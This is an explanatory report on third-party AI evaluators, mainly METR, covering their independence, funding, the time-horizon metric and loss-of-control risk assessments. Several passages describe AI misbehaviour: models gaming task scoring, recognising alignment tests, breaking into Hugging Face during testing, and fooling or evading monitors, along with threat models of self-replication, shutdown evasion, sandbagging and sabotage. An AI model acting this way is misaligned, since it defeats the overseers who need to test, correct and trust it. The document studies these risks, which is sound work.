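# Third-party AI evaluation organisations: their missions and their role in policy

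## What third-party evaluators do and what makes them independent

Third-party AI evaluators are outside organisations that test AI companies' most capable systems, review the companies' safety claims and report on severe risks. They work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In NPR's September 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for laws on independent verification.

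The companies also test their own systems, with inside knowledge that outsiders lack, but they have a product to sell. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology-policy blog. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that close-knit teams tend to suppress their own doubts, and that launch deadlines put pressure on safety staff to sign off early. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large AI companies' industry body, gives outsiders a more modest role. It says that in appropriate contexts they may help to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement expertise. Much of the argument over evaluators is about whether companies will let them try to disprove safety claims or only confirm them,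 which is a smaller job.

### Four kinds of work

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. In the simplest kind, testers ask the system a set of questions and score the answers. In newer kinds, they give it tools and a long task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets. Developers use the results to fix problems, and the cycle of testing and fixing repeats before they decide whether to release the system. For example, a developer that finds strong hacking ability may train the public version to refuse hacking requests.

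People often use the same word for three other activities. One is reviewing a company's own risk argument. The company has already done the experiments and drawn a conclusion about the danger, and the reviewer looks for gaps in the reasoning, perhaps without running any tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The concern was that a malicious user could retrain it for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI did that retraining itself to see how dangerous the result would be, and asked outsiders to criticise the method over several weeks, because few of them had the equipment to repeat it. It changed the procedure on their advice and explained why it turned down some suggestions.

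An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. An auditor may examine whether the company followed its own release rules, how well it guards the model against theft, and whether the procedures staff describe in interviews match the documented ones. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist in December 2025. Yet they count the non-profit METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at their lowest proposed level of assurance, where the auditor takes most company statements at face value. The line between a review and a light audit is therefore unclear, and readers can learn little from the word "audit" alone about how much was checked.

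After an incident, investigators work backwards through logs and messages to establish what the AI system did and which safeguards failed. One such incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Investigators learn about behaviour that no tester planned, but they depend on the records the company kept and agrees to share.

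### Who the evaluators are

In a first-party assessment, a company examines its own systems. In a contracted assessment, an outsider works to the company's brief and hands over the results. A third-party assessor is separate from the company and responsible for its own conclusions. These categories overlap in practice, since most third-party evaluators also sign contracts. OpenAI lists among its third-party collaborations an exercise in which experts tried biological scenarios on a model and filled in surveys to inform OpenAI's own judgement, which looks closer to contracted work. In the excerpts it has published from its agreements, OpenAI calls the outside assessor a "Supplier". An assessor's independence therefore depends more on the terms of its contract than on whether it has one.

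Several of the best-known evaluators are non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and reviews companies' risk reports. SecureBio tests models for biological knowledge and skills that might help someone cause a pandemic. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) works on how audits should be done. The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group whose members have written a first standard for evaluations, AEF-1.

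Commercial firms do similar work. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It also gives policy advice and sells a commercial product. Accenture, a large consulting firm, has agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access like that of employees.

The third group consists of government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, by agreement with the companies. Both countries belong to a ten-member network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) presents third-party evaluators as crucial to "trusted adoption"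 of AI, which is a different aim from preventing catastrophe. A state institute is a third party only in relation to the company, because it answers to a government that may want the industry to grow.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do this work under public supervision, roughly as in financial auditing. They doubt that governments, which struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, could do it all themselves.

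### The catastrophic risks they test for

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or humanity losing control of AI systems. People differ on how severe the harm must be to count as catastrophic. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder of evaluation research, gave a threat to billions of lives as its example in a call for proposals open until April 2025. Most of the work concerns three kinds of danger.

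Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Brundage and colleagues distinguish a passive form, in which people cannot monitor or correct a system, from an active one, in which the system resists them. Nobody can stage a full loss of control as a test, so evaluators look for capabilities and behaviours that could contribute to one. Open Philanthropy's list includes scheming, persuasion, a model's awareness of its own situation, and the ability to win in unfamiliar, hostile environments. Skill at AI research is also on the list, because systems that improve AI could speed up development beyond society's ability to respond.

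Evaluations of biological and chemical weapons risk usually assess "uplift", which is how much closer a model brings someone to making a weapon than they would get without it. OpenAI's expert panel, for instance, judged how much a model could help a motivated novice compared with a specialist like themselves.

Open Philanthropy wanted cyberattack tests that cover every stage of an attack and compare the results with what particular groups of attackers can do. Such tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that to build a properly hard one, he would have to buy unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

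All of these tests measure a precondition of catastrophe, not its probability. A model may be able to write a working attack but have good safeguards and careful users, and the targets may be well defended. Open Philanthropy complained that existing tests were too easy for a pass to "rule in" a serious risk, although a model that failed them was probably not dangerous. As models improve and start to pass, such tests no longer provide much information.

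### Why a test result is weaker evidence than it looks

The first difficulty is that results depend on the test setting. Alex Mallen, of the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to be sure results mean much outside the specific conditions of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that accuracy falls as testers move from a single model to a full product and then to several AI agents acting together, because each step adds sources of variation. Results can vary even for a single model. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs by chance, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently after an update.

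Results also depend on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers tried to draw out a capability. Testers choose the tools, the instructions, the budget and the "harness", the software that lets a model take many steps and keep track of them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do. A tester who could afford only a smaller budget would have reported that the model was less dangerous.

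Evaluations can also overstate a model's abilities, so alarming scores need checking as much as reassuring ones. When METR tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the task or the scoring. When those successes were not counted, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

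The hardest problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by indicating that high scores might lead its developers to remove the capability or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison condition. An unsafe model that recognises a test could also pass it, so a pass does little to distinguish it from a safe model. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

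Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluations are still among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that current systems that cheat on a task are not doing so for some long-term goal beyond it. That is good news about current systems, though Selsam could still be right about where AI is heading. A clean result deserves the least weight when the model had both a reason to behave well and a chance to notice the test.

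### The five parts of independence

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays it. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, and never makes it depend on the findings; some decline it. Brundage and colleagues consider that rule necessary but too weak, since an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, a limit that is hard to meet with so few clients. Refusing fees doesn't fully solve the problem either. METR accepts free computing and access to unreleased models from AI companies and says it takes no other payment, but it discloses that these benefits give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Charitable money has filled some of the funding gap. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent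 Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls that support unpredictable and proposes a common fund that the companies would pay into. This would make assessors less dependent on any one company, though the industry would still be paying them.

Staff and equity ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Many also own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

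Independence also depends on who chooses the question. An honest evaluator with a narrow brief can correctly answer a minor question while the serious risk goes unexamined. SecureBio says it decides its own methods and controls the analysis and write-up. The reviewers of gpt-oss had less freedom because they were commenting on an experiment OpenAI had designed.

Even evaluators who are free to choose their own questions are limited by their access to the model. Testers need a version without safeguards to find out the worst a model can do, and reading the model's reasoning helps them look for deception. OpenAI has given some evaluators one or the other, but Brundage and colleagues found that in late 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Evaluators may also have too little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10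 to 14 days' notice before a public release. AEF-1 treats at least 20 business days as often necessary. Some testers told Axios that they share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap.

Finally, independence depends on who controls publication. OpenAI's published excerpts require assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing it; the company says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy. SecureBio's policy lets developers identify confidential business information for redaction, but does not let them hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio also promises to say whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

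Companies have mostly granted access as a favour, which affects all five parts. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Lawmakers have only begun to change this voluntary arrangement.

A weakness in one part of an evaluator's independence can undo the other four. A non-profit might live on charitable grants, employ nobody with ties to an AI company, choose its own questions, and get full access to every model, including versions without safeguards, but sign contracts that let the companies veto publication. Suppose it tests ten models and finds nothing alarming in eight, but the other two can guide a novice through most of the steps to a dangerous virus. The companies could approve the eight reassuring reports and block the other two. Every published sentence would be true and the analysis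 unbiased, but the public would see only the eight clean results. Readers could correct for this if they knew about the veto and the missing reports, but they may not know, because in OpenAI's excerpts the terms of the agreement are themselves confidential.

### Five questions to ask of each evaluator

Organisations this different need common questions if anyone is to compare them.

1. What purpose does the organisation state? A body that wants businesses to trust AI and a body that fears human extinction may run the same test and draw different lessons from it.
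2. How does it relate to governments? It may belong to one, advise one, or campaign for laws that would create demand for its own services.
3. What does it claim about catastrophic risk, and does the claim rest on tests, on company documents or on judgement?
4. How independent is it on each of the five parts: money, staff ties, choice of question, access and publication?
5. What has its work changed? Brundage and colleagues credit UK AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release, which is about as clear as influence gets. A mention in a government paper is weaker evidence, because officials also cite findings that suit a decision they have already made.

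## METR: mission, funding and influence

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and one of the oldest evaluators of frontier AI. When TIME profiled it in March 2024, it was still the only safety-testing organisation that had partnered with leading AI companies. Others have since done so too. Two of METR's ideas have spread widely. One is the safety framework, a company policy that links measured capabilities to promised safeguards. The other is the time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

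### From ARC Evals to METR

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years working on safety and forecasting. She thought a neutral outside organisation should be developing evaluations. She was also one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and told TIME she expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. She started ARC Evals alone that year, under the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit.

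ARC Evals began by testing whether models could replicate themselves. It feared that a model could earn money, buy computing power to run copies of itself, and spread across the internet until nobody could switch it off. Barnes chose to focus on autonomy partly because testing for it takes less specialist knowledge than testing for biological weapons. The group published its first evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on 17 March 2023, according to METR's list of assessments. Models of that period were far from being able to spread in this way. A year later, the best models still gave vague answers when asked how they would spread copies of themselves, even with their safeguards removed.

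To make such a negative result informative, the researchers gave models as much help as they could: they searched for the prompts that produced the best performance, supplied useful tools, and trained models further on component skills such as finding information in many files. If a model still failed badly with this help, METR was fairly confident that it would fail on its own, and that a slightly stronger model would too. Barnes acknowledged that this margin shrinks as models improve. The method also requires a lot of access. METR later wrote that non-disclosure agreements had covered all of its pilot work with companies, and that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

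ARC Evals left ARC in December 2023 and became METR, with about 20 employees by the following spring. By then it was testing more broadly for autonomy, the ability to carry out complex tasks without oversight. Governments shared its concern about autonomy. Fifteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would test new models for self-replication, and the UK government had worked with METR when starting its own testing. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, was less sure that the science could support these plans, and told TIME that "the evals are not ready."

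### What changed in the mission statement

METR's earlier mission was to develop scientific methods for assessing catastrophic risks from AI systems' autonomous capabilities. It now describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about the capabilities of advanced AI, the associated risks and how well mitigations work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes".

METR first studied what AI systems can do, and now also studies what they might do and whether anyone could stop them. It widened its work partly because models have improved. When models could not survive on their own, a capability test was enough to show that they were safe in this respect. Once models can do much of what surviving on their own requires, evaluators also have to ask whether they would try it and whether their developers would notice.

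METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes early experiments on whether monitors can catch a model hiding what it is doing. In one, a model solved a PhD-level science problem while trying to convince an automated monitor that it was working in a different field. Monitors that could read the model's written reasoning were highly effective when the task required reasoning, largely because the model nearly always wrote down its plan for evading them. This result is encouraging but fragile, and METR also found that a small model trained directly against a monitor based on the much larger GPT-4o could learn to fool it.

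METR's audience has also changed. Methods are mainly useful to people who run tests, but METR now wants the public, governments and companies to use its findings in their decisions. Its role has grown from designing tests to investigating incidents and judging whole companies. In late 2025 it set out to assess the risk from the frontier AI industry as a whole, and it published its first such report in May 2026.

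Publishing may be the most demanding part of METR's new mission. A researcher can develop a good method under a confidentiality agreement, but such an agreement can prevent METR from fulfilling its new promise to both find and publish important evidence.

METR's mission is based on its expectation that AI systems will eventually be able to do most of what humans can do. It used to list finding new software vulnerabilities as an example of a future ability, but removed it because AI systems can now do this. Once AI systems are that capable of human work in general, METR argues, humanity could lose control of systems that are more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Few people want this, but it could happen by accident if decision-makers fail to see the danger or those who see it fail to coordinate. Nobody can predict the timing well, and events may move too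 fast for people to respond once the danger is obvious. METR concludes that the world needs early warnings backed by evidence, and ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce the risk.

This argument holds even if loss of control is unlikely, as long as it is a real possibility and waiting for unmistakable signs might mean waiting too long. The argument is weaker in assuming that a warning would lead to a response. Better evidence directly helps people see danger coming, but it does less to help companies coordinate, since two companies can agree that a risk is serious and each still keep going for fear of the other. Verification might help, because a company has more reason to slow down if it can check that its rivals are doing the same, but METR can do the checking only if the companies give it access.

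### Donors, governments and the conflict-of-interest policy

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and its supporters include The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The ban, as worded on METR's About page, does not mention investors or former employees, who may also own shares whose price could depend on an evaluator's findings.

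METR does take government money. The UK AI Security Institute funds it, works with it as a partner, and evaluates the same companies. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable general-purpose models, with methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. Neither source of funding gives METR an obvious reason to be lenient with a company, though both would matter more if METR were judging the governments' own policies. A company might also hesitate to give access to an organisation with a contract from its regulator, but the largest companies have continued to do so.

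METR's funding has grown very quickly. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The two figures are not quite comparable, since donors may pay out a commitment over several years. But less than a year earlier, METR had been asking for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work, far less in total than it has now raised. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff and will probably find it harder to hire experienced people than to raise money.

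Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR's highest priority is to assess companies accurately and impartially. It commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments. This is better than a general notice elsewhere because readers see the conflict next to the finding it might have affected. But disclosure does not remove the conflict, and METR itself decides how much mitigation is possible.

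METR has staff ties to AI companies, as is common in this field. Barnes came from OpenAI, as did Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked there as a data scientist before METR hired him in 2025. Cunningham presumably knows things about how AI companies work that an outsider would take months to learn, which is a reason both to hire him and to disclose the tie.

### Free tokens and dependence on access

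METR's About page calls the free tokens it gets from AI companies "significant" but does not give their value. OpenAI's internal usage gives a rough idea of what they could be worth. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. If 25 METR researchers used the same amount over 250 working days, the tokens would be worth $15 million a year, more than all of METR's contributions in 2024. METR may well use much less, but the calculation suggests that "no funding from AI companies" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds.

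Free tokens are defensible when METR uses them for a specific evaluation. An evaluator has to run the model somehow, and paying full price would send donors' money to the company it was testing, so the tokens are closer to access than to payment. They are harder to defend when METR uses them for general research and engineering, because they save it money it would otherwise have to raise. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably now pay for much of that use itself, which would make its independence easier to believe.

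Access is the more serious dependence, because METR cannot buy it. Of the 22 assessments on its list in October 2026, 19 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR has therefore shown that it can evaluate models without the developer's cooperation, but only when they are available to download. It could test a released American model through an ordinary paid account, but it would not see the version without safeguards or the company's internal records.

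Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report what happens to an auditor who publishes something unflattering: "Is my business going to dry up?" METR sells nothing to the companies, so it has no such business to lose. But a displeased company could decline the next evaluation, and METR would lose the evidence its reputation depends on.

METR's published work gives little sign that depending on companies for access has made it lenient. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), when METR studied the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic in 2026, the company used its right to remove non-public information to take out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR disclosed this and admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. An organisation anxious to please would have said less. But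 the episode also shows a problem with depending on access, which is that METR could be completely honest and still be unable to give readers the means to check its conclusion. Outsiders also cannot see which questions METR never asked because it expected a company to refuse.

METR has denied having official oversight relationships with all the leading AI companies. It did not want people to assume that it would tell them if anything really concerning were happening, because it worried that this belief would make companies look safer than they were. At the time, it could not promise to be available at short notice to evaluate every company thoroughly, but it considered the companies' reluctance to share access and information a bigger obstacle than its own capacity. More funding has since eased the capacity problem, but access still depends on the companies' consent.

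### The safety-framework idea and its limits

METR says that it prototyped an approach in which developers match their safeguards to their models' measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. Under such a policy, a company names a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and commits to testing for it. If a model has that capability, the company must have certain protections in place, such as better security against theft of the model or stronger limits on what users can do with it. In the strict version, the company stops developing or deploying the model until those protections are ready.

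This design is attractive because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic gives up little by promising to pause at a threshold he thinks is decades away. The design also creates a need for evaluators, because the policy depends on knowing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

METR later analysed twelve published policies and found shared components, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and safeguards on deployment. The similarities are good evidence that the idea spread, but they don't show how much METR contributed, since the companies were also under pressure from governments and had safety staff with ideas of their own. METR has continued to advise companies on their policies, which creates another conflict of interest, like the one accountants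 worry about when auditors review systems they helped to design. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, so it has no consulting fees to lose, but it may still find it awkward to criticise a policy it helped to write.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The pause was the hardest part of the policy to honour, and Anthropic removed it just as models were becoming capable enough for it to matter, although a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. METR could advise against such a change but had no power to prevent it.

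Anthropic's new policy relies heavily on risk reports, in which the company makes its case for how dangerous its models are. METR reviewed part of the first report in May. The new policy therefore gives outside evaluators more to examine, but it weakens the commitment that a bad finding would have triggered. On this evidence, METR has strongly influenced the form of company safety policies but has had much less influence on whether companies keep the most burdensome promises in them.

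### How the time horizon works

Models reach nearly full marks on most AI tests soon after researchers publish them, and the next test uses a different scale, so nobody can draw a long trend through the scores. METR's solution in 2025 was to measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how this let METR combine three sets of tasks, from 66 single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which experts can spend eight hours.

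METR has skilled people attempt the tasks and records their times. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and p(t) is the model's probability of completing it. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. For an 80% chance of success, the task has to be shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/β), so with β close to 1, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, fits this pattern, with a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

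A 16-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that take a skilled person 16 hours. It does not mean that the model works for 16 hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in that time.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, but more recent estimates are closer to four.

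The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors obsessing over METR's chart of AI progress, and companies competing for the highest score. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford called the evaluations "hugely influential" well beyond Silicon Valley. It is unclear whether this influence serves METR's mission. A chart meant to warn people about rapid progress can also persuade investors to pay for more of it, and the newspaper links the chart to the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres and chips. The chart's effect on spending is at least as visible as any effect on safety, although investors would surely have found other justifications for the money.

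### How uncertain the measurements are

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein insisted that people should take its warnings about noise seriously. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. After METR (2026) enlarged the test in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) adds that METR had estimated the human times for long tasks more often than it had measured them.

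The scale may also be uneven. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This most affects the middle of the chart, where the jump from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 fell almost entirely within the easy stretch and so probably overstates how much the models improved. Outside that stretch, Fithian found the relation close to linear, which makes the doublings since early 2025 more comparable with one another, however noisy each estimate is.

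On 20 November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by publishing results from a new set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set contains tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks related to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the main results are that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

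In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Even so, METR rated the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

These two results on evaluation design can both be true, because a design can score as passable without being one a researcher would want to use. The difference matters for the risk METR worries about, because AI systems that speed up AI research by themselves would need to choose good questions as well as write good code. That judgement is also hard to train, because developers can't quickly and automatically check whether a research direction was good. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain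 difficult to establish. Three or four ratings by human judges, with a vague boundary between bad and useful, cannot support a trend line like the one that made the original chart famous.

### Does the benchmark match real work?

METR's researchers have openly acknowledged that the original tasks are artificial. A computer can score all of them, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. None involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes. Nathan Witkin quotes this list in *Against the METR graph* and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers, and thinks the researchers have disclosed this flaw less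 clearly.

Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low success rate for any tool people want to rely on, and that the chart covers only software tasks. METR partly answers the first point by publishing 80% horizons as well. On the second, it analysed nine benchmarks in areas including scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found generally similar rates of improvement. This supports the trend beyond software, but does not show that benchmark performance carries over to a workplace.

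*The Real World vs the Graphs*, published by the technology writer Ramez Naam in November 2026, compared estimates in the style of METR's chart with AI systems' performance on real work, using data that AI companies had released on their own research. The systems reached an 80% success rate on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure generously to allow for tasks that the researchers had described ambiguously or that nobody could have solved. The METR-style estimates were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI systems could complete at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than an extension of the chart would predict.

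Naam compared these figures with time horizons he estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than with METR's own measurements of the same models. He based the conversion on the relation between the index and time horizons in older models. Some of the gap may come from that conversion, but more comes from how METR times people. Its human times are for a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster, as METR had recognised. Allowing for a factor of ten would reduce the unexplained gap from a factor of 33 or 41 to three or four, which is still large enough to undermine a forecast.

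OpenAI's data also suggest that the relationship between task length and success rate differs between real work and METR's benchmark. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated at two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Their 50% horizon on real work was thus probably around two hours, roughly eight times Naam's figure of 16 minutes for the 80% horizon. For Mythos on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon. So AI systems seem to fail fairly often on real work even when the task is short. The kind of work also matters, as OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models at scale.

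Naam is right that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to an AI system. His evidence is weaker against using horizons to detect rapid capability growth early, which is the use METR needs most. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% in the same seven months. Horizons can show the direction of change correctly even if they misstate the level of capability, provided that the people who act on them know whether they are relying on the direction or the level.

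## METR's reports on the risk of losing control

A time horizon measures how well an AI system does on a set of tasks. To draw a conclusion about catastrophe from that measurement, METR also has to judge how much ability a catastrophe would require and whether people would stop it in time. In 2025 METR mostly assessed this risk one model at a time. In 2026 it published an assessment of four companies together, and it has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about its own models.

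### The GPT-5 evaluation

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 shortly before its release in August 2025. It considered three threat models, meaning ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe or make one more likely. The system might speed up AI research so much that people could no longer manage the results. It might replicate itself and evade shutdown, which was the danger METR first tested for. Or it might mislead researchers and sabotage their work, leaving them unprepared for a more dangerous successor.

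METR compared GPT-5's measured ability with the ability a system would need to do these things. At the time, it put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, far short of what the model would need to run a hidden operation for months. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by any of these routes. It also tried to judge the risk from near-future models, which matters because a developer may start using an improved version before anyone outside has tested it.

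In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR explained why it was willing to rely on benchmarks for this purpose. AI agents had improved fairly smoothly and had rarely done as well in the real world as on benchmarks, so METR treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real ability. The artificial tidiness that critics complain about in METR's tasks strengthens this argument, because a model that falls well short of the threshold even on tasks that overstate its ability is probably further short in practice. The argument gets weaker as models approach the threshold, and it fails if a model deliberately underperforms on the tests.

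METR therefore used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But METR could not see how OpenAI had trained the model, and some kinds of training could make the reasoning misleading. It asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. METR later published a similar checklist. One item was that the developer had not penalised the model for writing about deception, since a penalty might teach it to deceive without writing about it. Another was that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company.

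Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the public version left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of these omissions affected the conclusions. Readers still had to trust METR's account of OpenAI's answers, and METR had to trust that those answers were correct.

### Four companies assessed together

Companies use their best models internally before they sell them, so an evaluation timed to a public release can come late. In a reply that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. During those four months, most of the danger from a misbehaving model would have been inside Anthropic and among a few partners.

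METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was an attempt to study this earlier stage. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company and asked which non-public details it could disclose. It then wrote the public report, published in May.

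The companies approved these disclosures but had no editorial control, according to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more independence than some of its earlier agreements, which had required a company's approval before METR could publish.

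The companies kept other kinds of influence. Any company could leave the pilot without METR telling the public, until that company approved the use of its information. A fifth company could therefore have taken part and withdrawn when the findings looked bad, without readers knowing. Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to the conclusions. METR said that, except where noted, it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, though some interesting supporting detail had been removed.

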